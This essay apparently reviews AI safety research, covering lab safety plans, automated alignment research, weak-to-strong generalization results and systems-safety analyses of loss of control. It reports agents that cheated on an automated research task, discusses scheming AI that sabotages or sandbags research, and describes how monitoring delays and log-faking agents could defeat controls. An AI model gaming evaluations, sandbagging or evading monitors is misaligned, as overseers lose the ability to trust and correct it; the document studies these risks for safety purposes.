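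Much of Bowman's first chapter concerns rules and outside scrutiny. He proposed testing Anthropic's safety policy by imagining that another company adopted it and gave the job of implementing it to someone who thought fears about AGI were nonsense. A well-written policy should still keep that company safe, or at least make any failure very visible. He thought the most urgent safety need that Anthropic could not meet itself was for widely trusted outside organisations that could judge whether a company's systems were safe. He also wanted Anthropic to help governments strengthen society's defences, for instance by protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack.

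Bowman called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter, subject to strict safety constraints, arguing that Anthropic can't do useful safety research without the most capable models. His third chapter lists no tasks. If Anthropic still had major decisions to make by then, he wanted it to help hand them to institutions with democratic legitimacy, some of which might not exist yet.

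One commenter on *The Checklist* summarised this as perfectly solving alignment and then handing things over to the government. They objected that Bowman had neither listed concrete research bets that might produce a perfect solution nor argued that the situation after the handover would be acceptable. They worried that the government would then build wildly superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and wanted it to wait perhaps five years or more first. This is a good criticism of the plan's last stage. The commenter was writing a technical safety plan of their own, and was criticising Bowman's for paying too little attention to politics.

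Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the limits of the company's technical work most plainly. It identifies four sources of severe harm: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its plan addresses only misuse and misalignment. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The researchers therefore did not think that solving alignment would remove every danger. Against misalignment, they proposed training and oversight to produce an aligned model, and monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the model was misaligned anyway. The paper leaves open whether anyone at the company gives structural risks comparable effort.

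### When the research does not work

The plans differ most in how they address failure. OpenAI dealt with it in a footnote. If the team did not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let the company and the wider community "plan appropriately", but OpenAI did not say whether that might mean stopping.

Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems". The company's job would then be to gather evidence that safety methods cannot work and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. In a slightly less pessimistic case, it might support halting AI progress while research continued. Bowman likewise wanted Anthropic to prepare to pause for as long as it took to develop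 adequate safeguards, even though this might threaten the company's survival.

These plans therefore include the option not to build, but that choice depends on technical evidence that may come too late. Anthropic warned that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. In 2025 its alignment team wrote that it would ideally understand alignment thoroughly before relying on AI to do alignment research. The team thought it was unlikely to reach that understanding in time, and "even less likely" to know that it had.

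Making a halt a last resort also gives the laboratory a lot of control over when to consider one. Pi's complaint that safety research addresses how to deploy AGI and not whether to build it partly applies here. Anthropic considered whether to build it, but the only kind of reason it gave not to was that nobody could make it safe. None of the three scenarios covers the possibility that the public might not want superintelligence even if it were safe.

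### Alignment as product development

Another explanation for the technical emphasis is commercial. In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, Jessica Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, argued that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Dai focused on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, and joked that the marketing focus group was the original version of RLHF.

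Companies trained their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Dai thought those goals were reasonable for a chatbot that people would pay for, but that nobody would choose them specifically to prevent extinction. She also thought the method taught models to sound good without changing much underneath. ChatGPT and Claude had learned to avoid slurs, but when she asked them to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both produced a stereotype, a shy, diligent girl called Mei.

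She also blamed the philosopher Bostrom for making alignment sound like a job for engineers, quoting an interview in which he said "that's a technical problem". The remark itself is only about alignment, though, and his book on superintelligence treated competition between projects as a separate danger. Her stronger point was that the usual catastrophe stories depend on people choosing to give AI systems power over important decisions and resources such as the electricity grid, a choice that better training doesn't address.

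Dai found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions were so good for building products. She did not want the companies to stop, and she did not say that alignment research was worthless.

Anthropic had already answered part of this argument in its essay on its core views. It argued that RLHF was safety research because later methods built on it, such as training a model on written principles and automating the search for harmful behaviour. It also argued that more honest and obedient models could help with alignment research, and that other companies would have a reason to invest in alignment if it made products more valuable. This is a reasonable defence of RLHF, since a technique can be both useful and profitable. But it doesn't answer the question about priorities, because companies may neglect safety work that isn't profitable.

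What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team suggests this can happen. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year after announcing it, following the resignations of Sutskever and Leike. Six people familiar with the team's work told him it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years or some other schedule. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

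OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After Leike criticised the company, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said publicly that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and they emphasised rigorous testing.

This episode supports Dai's view of the companies more than her view of the research. The team was short of chips, and its research on how to supervise systems smarter than people was of little immediate use to customers. The episode also fits poorly with the charge of solutionism, because a company that believed a technical solution would save the world would presumably have funded one. OpenAI appears to have neglected both the institutions and the technical work.

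### Judging research that people cannot check

Automated alignment research could fail even with all the computing power it needs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, analysed how in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* His milestone, taken from Leike, was AI that does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks reaching it matters because making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and few.

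Carlsmith worries most about evaluation. If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can't train an AI to do the good kind or know when to trust the results. He also considers scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals and may sabotage the research or hold back its best efforts. Lastly, a laboratory might not give the work enough time, staff or computing power, as happened at OpenAI.

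Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can check by experiment or mathematical proof. He thinks AI could do much of this work safely, and that the results could help people automate the rest, which he calls "conceptual alignment research". That includes arguments about how systems that don't exist yet will behave, which may be impossible to test by experiment. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at success but calls failure "unfortunately plausible". Even if the effort fails, he argues, automated researchers could produce evidence of the danger, which would be needed in Anthropic's pessimistic scenario.

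A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that empirical and conceptual research can be separated so cleanly. Experimenters often measure something other than what they think they are measuring, and noticing this takes conceptual work. For example, an AI could run many well-run experiments on "honesty" using a test that actually detects whether a model sounds confident.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that before developers run a more capable system, they need an overall estimate of the chance that it isn't scheming. They can't test this by putting the system somewhere it could do serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty, and decide how much these reveal about scheming. Somebody also has to judge whether the research as a whole has missed anything important. The paper calls these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that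 lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Its central argument applies even if the AI isn't scheming, because an AI doing honest research can still make mistakes that nobody catches.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four reasons why mistakes made by AI systems doing research may be harder to catch than those made by people. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones reviewers tend to miss. The errors may also look unlike human ones. Some of the systems' arguments may be too hard for people to assess. And copies of the same model, or models with similar training, may all make the same mistake, so a second model's opinion is a weaker check than a second person's.

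Testing the finished system doesn't get around this. *Automation collapse* points out that people who validate automated research through experiments still have to establish that the resulting system is safe, much as they would if a person had invented the method.

### What the experiments have found

In December 2023, five months after the Superalignment announcement, the team published a study of whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves. No such system was available, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman AI.

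They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which showed the best it could do. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the difference that the large model makes up despite its poor teacher:

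PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 70% after learning from it, and the large model's ceiling is 80%, then PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small one, and 1 means it reached its ceiling despite the small model's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues hoped the large model wouldn't simply copy its teacher's errors, because its earlier training had already taught it a lot and it might need the labels only to identify the task. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap after learning from a model at roughly the level of GPT-2, a much weaker system from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced its own confident answers.

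Other tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest teachers. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the basic method usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. That result matters most for alignment, because companies use this kind of prediction to train their assistants.

Burns and colleagues also tried the chain of successors in Leike's plan, using a small model to train a slightly larger one, and so on. This helped with chess, made little difference to the language tasks in early trials and did not help with predicting preferences. They warned that supervising a superhuman model might be harder than their tests suggested. Their large model had learned from text written by people who could already do the tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out. A superhuman model might also be very good at imitating human mistakes. A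 later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that the main limits included the quality of the teacher and the training objective.

By 2026, AI systems were working on the same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (including Leike, by then at Anthropic) gave it to nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days, or 800 combined hours, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 would raise the large model's score from 60% to 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 would raise it to 79.4%.

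The agents' best method also worked on new tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method worked in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, it produced no significant improvement. The researchers suspected that they had not adapted the method well enough, but also thought the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they worked with.

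The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer. Another was supposed to judge whether pieces of code were correct, but it ran them to find out. The researchers were able to catch and disqualify these entries because they understood the task. People may not have that understanding when the research concerns systems smarter than they are.

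Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that the researchers chose this problem because it suited automation. The agents could aim at a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack. PGR needs an answer key, so nobody could calculate it for a task that people can't judge. Anthropic suggested that if agents found a method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train AI for less measurable research. It also expected that the main bottleneck might shift from thinking of ideas to evaluating experiments.

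In the August 2026 paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten familiar chatbot faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model. They had to improve the model's scores on several tests at once without making it noticeably worse at general tasks. Their best methods also reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

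Chen and colleagues compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for at least a year. The best automated method beat the human ideas on all seven faults for which people had submitted any. The comparison favored the agents, because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning entry was the best of roughly 150. The researchers acknowledged this and thought that people should choose the tests and refine the methods while agents searched for promising ones. They also found that improving results on a single test did not improve results elsewhere, so people still had to decide which set of tests captured the fault.

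Choosing the next experiment takes judgement too. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this judgement on eight AI research tasks, including one type that involved making models resist hostile prompts. The models and 24 human experts decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The best expert on each task needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach a comparable result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months.

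Every task in Jaffe and Sherburn's study came with a clear score, and they did not test whether models could choose a problem worth solving. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best experts at deciding whether a result was real. Those experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. No final entry, from a human or a model, contained a wholly new component.

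A test of judgement without a score gave a very different result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as guessing, although in TasteVal it had roughly matched the human experts on four tasks.

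Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77% by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only confident judgements and pairs with a clear gap in scores. Leike's plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, but these experts found it hard to evaluate which safety research to pursue.

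### Why success would not settle the charge

By late 2026, then, AI could do alignment research well and cheaply when someone supplied a good measure of success. Carlsmith had expected this part to be easiest. If automated researchers also managed the harder part and discovered how to align any system, that would raise *p*, the chance that adequate safety practices exist, but would not by itself raise *q*, the chance that everyone who matters follows them.

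For this reason, a researcher can expect the plan to work without holding the strong belief that technology is sufficient. Bowman hoped that AI would do most of the remaining technical work, but still wanted outside judges and legitimate institutions. If the plan failed, that would not show the critics were right, since someone could think technology was sufficient and be unable to produce it.

The plan gives a company that adopts it a safety reason to keep building, because its first step requires AI about as capable as a human expert. The usual defence is that others will build such systems anyway, so it is better to use them for alignment work. That defence depends on the claim that nobody can stop the others, which MIRI disputes in its draft treaty. Casper's objection that alignment work can encourage companies to build more also applies to the plan.

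However, automated researchers could also work on *q*. The commenter who criticised the end of Bowman's plan wanted to use vast amounts of AI labour to make international agreements easier, for example by improving satellite tracking of data centres and methods for verifying that countries keep their promises. Bowman wanted AI tools that help people forecast, reach consensus and make high-stakes decisions. None of the 2026 experiments described here tested AI on this kind of work.

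## Sociotechnical and systems-safety work inside AI safety research

Google DeepMind's researchers left structural risks out of their safety plan. The field had known of this category for six years, since AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set it out in a 2019 Lawfare article, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought people divided the dangers of AI too neatly into accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend, and misuse, where someone deliberately uses it to do harm. Both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They gave the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. By their account, the car detected her early enough to stop, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside the competition.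 Treating her death as an accident to be fixed with better braking software overlooks the competitive pressure that led the engineers to turn off the brake.

AI can also change the situation people are in. If better image analysis lets one nuclear power find another's missiles, the second country has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, even though nothing has malfunctioned and nobody has misused anything. Making the image analysis more reliable would increase this risk.

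Zwetsloot and Dafoe came from the governance side of AI safety. Technical researchers have made similar arguments since 2020, and some have taken the idea further.

### Technical agendas with society in them

Before he argued against pivotal acts, Critch wrote a research agenda with David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, titled *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020). It examines how twenty-nine areas of AI research might each affect humanity's chances of survival. Its main concept is "prepotence". A technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the world at least as much as humanity has, and people couldn't stop it once it had started. A single machine with bad goals could be prepotent, but so could thousands of systems that belong to different companies and interact in ways nobody planned.

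Critch and Krueger sorted research by how many people give the instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. Much alignment work deals with one person and one system. Once there are several of each, somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority and who is responsible for the damage when two companies' systems interact badly. They warned that none of their twenty-nine research directions was sure to help if people deployed the results "without adequate forethought and oversight".

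Critch later argued more bluntly that no technical advance is safe in itself. An obedient AI will help its user build an unsafe one, and tools for understanding a model also help developers improve it faster. He wanted technical staff to explicitly model who will receive their ideas and how those people will use them, though he admitted he had no recipe for doing so. One reader replied that work on obedience could still be worth doing without such a model if an AI with badly specified goals is much more likely to destroy the world than an AI that obeys the wrong people. That may be right, but it relies on a guess about how much harm the wrong people would do, which is already a crude social model.

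Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika borrowed from modern accident research. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), they criticised the habit of looking for one root cause, and described safety as a property that emerges from a whole organisation and its technology. They listed indirect influences on safety, such as the attitudes of the people who build a system (its "safety culture") and the cost of safety features. Making a safety feature cheaper, for example, makes designers in a hurry more likely to include it, even though it fixes no particular failure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) illustrates safety culture with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened after pressure to keep launching had overtaken concern for safety at NASA.

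Hendrycks and Mazeika engage with systems safety less deeply than it first appears. They were advising people who write machine learning papers, and they discuss safety culture largely as something those papers might influence. Finding out how to stop a company from launching an AI system when its managers want to would take a different kind of research.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

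*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) goes further than any of these, describing a scenario in which people permanently lose control of their future even though no AI seizes power and no group of AIs conspires.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They think it helps that people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but that the more important reason is that these institutions can't run without people. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. Firms therefore mostly make things that people want, and people pay for them with money they earned at other firms. Governments that depend on taxes from their citizens' work likewise have a reason to give them a say.

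Suppose AI can do almost every job better and more cheaply. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and ordinary customers lose influence. Governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, so they have less reason to listen to voters. The firms that gain most spend some of their money to change laws and public opinion in favour of more automation, which makes them richer still.

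People might remain comfortable for a long time on dividends or government payments while having less and less control over the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford the necessities.

The scenario exposes a gap in the formula *p* × *q*, the chance that adequate safety practices exist multiplied by the chance that everyone who matters follows them. If "adequate" means that an AI reliably does what its operator wants, both numbers could equal 1 and people could still end up powerless. Kulveit and colleagues directly reject the strong version when they say that methods for aligning individual systems "are not sufficient" and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Krueger is one of the co-authors,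 so this is hard to dismiss as coming from outsiders who don't understand alignment.

It is unclear how likely this scenario is. The commenter who told Casper that aligned, highly competent AI would make most coordination problems solvable would presumably expect people to foresee it and use their AI systems to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those who resist the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't. This is more convincing for firms than for governments, since a government still accountable to voters could arrange to share AI profits before wages collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts in which humans lose influence gradually assume AI progress continues uninterrupted throughout. That assumption may not hold, because the disruption could also deprive AI companies of customers and political support.

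Other risk researchers have adopted the idea anyway. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a pathway based on it, in which AI displaces workers who then can't pay for basic needs. Much of the remedy for this pathway is managing how society absorbs AI once the technology exists and making sure people can still support themselves.

### Where control gets lost

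Systems safety is an older engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole organisation and its controls. Engineers in the 1940s began analysing accidents as chains of broken parts and human errors. This approach worked less well once machines ran on software, because a system could now cause an accident even when every component worked as specified. In the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed treating accidents as failures of control instead. She and John Thomas turned this idea into System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards.

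The basic unit is a loop in which a controller (a person, program or organisation) takes an action that constrains some process, then receives feedback on how the process responded. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems* that the controller also needs a model of the process, and that control can fail because that model is wrong. It can also fail because the feedback never arrives or the action comes too late. Loops can be layered, so a regulator may control a company that controls a team that controls a machine.

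Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied the method to an early stage in the release of a frontier model, when a company gives a new coding agent to its own engineers. They constructed a generic company from documents that real developers had published, and assumed that it already had reasonable safeguards, including monitoring, restricted access and human review of code. The analysis runs roughly as follows:

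1. **Decide what must not happen.** One unacceptable loss is that people lose control of the company's own code and infrastructure. A hazard that could lead there is a set of safeguards too weak for what the new model can actually do.
2. **Draw the loops.** A safety team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and the agent changes the code. Logs and reports carry information back up.
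3. **Look for unsafe actions.** The safety team can shut down a running copy of the agent. This becomes unsafe if the team does it too late, after the agent has produced something dangerous.
4. **Work out how that could happen.** The warning might sit in a queue. Or the team might see it at once, but have to wait for the company's approval procedure.

In this scenario, the monitor, the team and the off switch all work, but control is lost because of the delays between them. Carlucci and colleagues discuss a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that issued one command every ten seconds would issue 180 commands in that time. Better alignment would make it less likely that any of them did harm, but testing the model alone would not reveal the backlog of commands waiting to be reviewed.

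They also looked at how good safeguards can weaken during ordinary work. When the company upgrades the model, the agent's abilities change overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Reviewers read the agent's explanation along with its code, so they tend to check whether the two match. After some months, the agent has written many of the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

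Their most telling result came from reading the companies' published safety frameworks as if they were designs for a control system. The frameworks gave someone the authority to expand a deployment before an audit, but gave nobody the matching authority to shrink it. They mentioned a power to pause or restrict use but didn't specify who held it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may well have such people and not disclose them. They also had no internal data, so they couldn't confirm that any of the hazards occur in practice, and they expect other analysts would draw the control loops differently.

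A deeper difficulty in applying this tradition to AI is that its analysis of gradual decay assumes everyone and everything in the system is doing its best under imperfect conditions. An AI that deliberately evades its monitors breaks that assumption, and this is the danger alignment researchers tend to fear most. *Engineering a safer world*, an essay that shares its title with a book by Leveson, tries to extend her loops to cover it. Most industrial machines can't tamper with the people and institutions that control them, but an AI agent could fake the logs its operator relies on, and AI systems could help sway lawmakers or the public. The essay therefore treats loss of control as a series of breaches at different levels, each making the next easier, and looks for ways to strengthen regulators and courts as well as monitoring.

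### Dobbe's advice and its limits

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, has been urging AI safety researchers to learn from this tradition for years. His chapter *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) translated Leveson's lessons into advice for AI developers. For example, reliable components don't guarantee a safe system, and operators' errors usually reflect the conditions they work in.

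Three years later, Dobbe (2025) found that the lesson was still largely unlearned. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* responded to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had prepared ahead of a summit in Paris. Dobbe observed that the report dealt mainly with technical ways of reducing risk, while conceding that these couldn't reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. The report endorsed systems safety, but left this out of its executive summary. He explained that computer scientists and software engineers dominate the field and naturally use the tools they know, and that other industries also took decades to develop good safety practices. He still called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron because, in his view, safety only makes sense for a particular arrangement of people and machines with a particular purpose.

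The International AI Safety Report is decent evidence for the weak version, at least about what an official agenda emphasised in early 2025. It is much weaker evidence of what its contributors believed. Casper, one of the contributors, clearly doesn't think technology is enough. Dobbe himself notes that the report discussed competition between companies and how little governments know about what those companies are building.

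Systems safety can also fall into the solutionism trap. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, built a framework on Leveson's ideas. They stated that it was not meant for deciding whether to train or deploy more capable systems, and it takes the existence of those systems as given. They demonstrated the framework on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor people's chats. Selbst and colleagues would want to ask first whether the agency should be doing this monitoring.

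Shalaleh Rismani, who has worked with Dobbe on adapting STPA to AI, acknowledged a related limit at the Stanford workshop in November 2023. The method assumes that analysts already know which losses they care about and have some control over the system. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but Rismani and colleagues point out that people agree much less about which outcomes of AI count as losses. Somebody therefore has to settle a political disagreement before the engineering analysis can start.

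### Attempts to join the camps

At that workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT drew on a result from technical alignment theory. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that, under fairly mild assumptions, a powerful optimiser told about only some of the things a person values eventually makes that person arbitrarily worse off, because it sacrifices whatever was left out to get more of what was included. Stanford HAI reports that he then applied the same mathematics to people instead of values. If a system's designers leave one group's interests out of its objective, the system will make that group worse off rather than just deny it the benefits. One of the field's standard reasons for fearing AI is therefore also a reason to let more people shape it. Audience members noted that the proof treats the interests as independent of one another, which real interests often aren't.

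Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on those principles performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own and showed slightly less bias. Some participants doubted that private companies should run democratic exercises at all, a concern that improving the model would not resolve.

A separate set of conversations, mostly at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley, led Curtis, Iyer and colleagues to publish *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* the following year. Some of its fifteen proposals, such as better interpretability, would fit into any technical agenda. Others concern liability law, support for whistleblowers, and ways for the public to deliberate about AI and have real power over the outcome. The agenda leaves out suggestions that didn't involve new research, such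 as creating public institutions and changing corporate structure. That is reasonable for a research agenda. But a field made up of researchers will tend to produce papers, and if what's missing is an institution, another paper about institutions may not help much.

Krueger helped write that agenda too. In a talk called *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he reminded an audience from the safety community that theirs is "not purely a technical problem". He blamed companies' incentives, as *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* does, and imagined a developer who could make a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Many people would take that bet, but if they took it a million times in total, humanity's chance of surviving would be about 37%.

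He also described a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough to sell long before it becomes trustworthy, so partial success can raise the risk. He did not think even full success would be enough. He asked the audience to imagine everyone waking up a thousand times smarter, or only Sam Altman waking up a million times smarter, and doubted that existing laws and norms would be adequate in either case.

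Krueger concluded that people may have to "forgo AI to a significant extent" for a long time and should start preparing for that. So he holds neither the strong belief nor the view that AI is inevitable. His other remarks support the weak version, though. He said that almost all the technical work people usually talk about leaves out support for governance, and that as far as he could tell, nobody in his community really understood the AI ethics researchers whose expertise they needed.

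### Marginal, or just focused on extinction?

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) used the traps described by Selbst and colleagues to compare AI safety with two neighbouring fields. They found that AI safety did consider society, but that this inquiry "remains limited to catastrophic risk evaluation" where humanity's survival is at stake. They also thought it handled technology's effects on society in "a narrowly formal manner", with tools from game theory and economics that assume perfectly rational agents. One author worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

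Their complaint about the focus on extinction still applies to much of the work since. Critch and Krueger wrote about human survival, and Kulveit and colleagues care about gradual disempowerment because it could end in extinction or something similar. But solutionism is a belief about what would fix a harm, and researchers can hold or reject it whichever harm they study. Kulveit and colleagues locate the causes of extinction in wages, taxes and lobbying. A researcher could just as easily study racial bias, a harm that Andrus and colleagues take seriously, and believe that better training data would cure it.

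In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) think most safety researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, but they argue that many use a narrower definition in practice. Some organisations describe the field as preventing catastrophes from future systems, which marginalises work on bias or privacy. Other people treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject that definition because it would exclude licensing proposals and philosophical arguments about how advanced AI might behave, and because companies could then claim to care about safety while ignoring both. Dobbe might disagree with this description of safety engineering, since he wants social factors at its centre, but the warning still applies to anyone who adopts the engineering methods without the social factors.

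They base this on definitions from prominent papers, websites and organisations, which shows that the narrow ideas are influential but not how many researchers hold them. Their own broad definition also has a gap, since they say questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. So someone who asks whether the public wants AGI at all, as Pi does, might be doing valuable work that even this definition doesn't count as AI safety.

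AI safety research has clearly taken up more sociotechnical and systems-safety work than it had in 2021. *Engineering a safer world* was written by someone who did this kind of risk modelling at the British government's AI safety institute in 2024. The study by Carlucci and colleagues came out of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, so at least one of the field's training programmes now supports work on organisational failure. Nathan Lambert, one of the critics in 2021, spoke at the Stanford workshop and co-wrote the joint agenda.

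However, several of these works share contributors. Krueger contributed to the 2020 agenda, the joint agenda and *Gradual Disempowerment*. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini worked on both the joint agenda and *What Is AI Safety?*, whose other author, Jacqueline Harding, co-wrote the report on the Stanford workshop. Sean Fillingham contributed to both of the recent applications of Leveson's method to loss of control. A small group can write many papers, which is a reason to count papers across the whole field before judging how marginal this work is.

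## Counts of papers, people and money

In counts of published AI safety research, most papers are technical, partly because of how the people counting selected them. Staff and grants appear more evenly split between technical and other work. These figures are evidence about the weak version of the charge, which concerns where effort goes, but not the strong version, which concerns what researchers believe.

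### What the paper counts leave out

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined terms for AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align". They added papers connected to eleven influential works, screened nearly 2,800 in all and kept 383. Their search ended on 1 November 2023.

The largest group of papers proposed algorithms and tested them. The most common concern was noise and outliers, for instance a classifier that performs badly because some of its training labels are wrong. The least common of the eight types of risk was "undesirable behavior", which covers agents that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction and includes a few papers on malevolent superintelligence.

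Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh welcomed this pattern. They argued that it makes AI safety a natural extension of ordinary safety engineering, such as work on reliable aircraft, and that people shouldn't equate the field with fear of extinction. Dobbe would probably like it less, because work on noisy data makes one component more reliable but doesn't address the rest of the system.

However, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms. A paper on liability law, or on whether anyone should build AGI, would probably not meet that criterion. They also left out forum posts and most preprints, where the AI safety community publishes much of its work. Their review is therefore good evidence of what engineers publish under the heading of safety, but not of how alignment researchers divide their effort.

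In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) looked for papers on whether AI behaves in socially desirable ways. They started with about 37,000 abstracts published between 2022 and August 2025 in conferences and journals on language processing, and used keywords and automatic sorting to cut these to 790. Three annotators then read the titles and abstracts of the remaining papers. They judged that 497 were about alignment, and that 281 of these dealt with text and had a social focus.

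Dönmez and Falenska concluded that even these 281 papers concentrate on technical optimisation and safety constraints. In the largest group, of 75 papers, researchers train models on people's preferences and usually treat the ratings as a stand-in for social values, without examining the reasons behind them. This fits what Selbst and colleagues call the formalism trap. Another 32 papers concern safety constraints, such as getting a model to refuse harmful requests from users who try to trick it. When the annotators labelled what researchers in each paper wanted to align a model's behaviour with, they most often chose "underspecified".

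The two technical groups make up 107 of the 281 papers, or 38%. Papers on bias, values, morality and culture make up 111, or 40%. So the claim that the literature is mainly technical depends more on how researchers handle their topics than on the topics themselves. Many of the papers on morality, for example, turn it into a benchmark. None of the ten clusters that Dönmez and Falenska found concerns law, corporate power or the option not to build. This is weak evidence about the whole field, because people who write about treaties rarely send their work to a computational linguistics conference.

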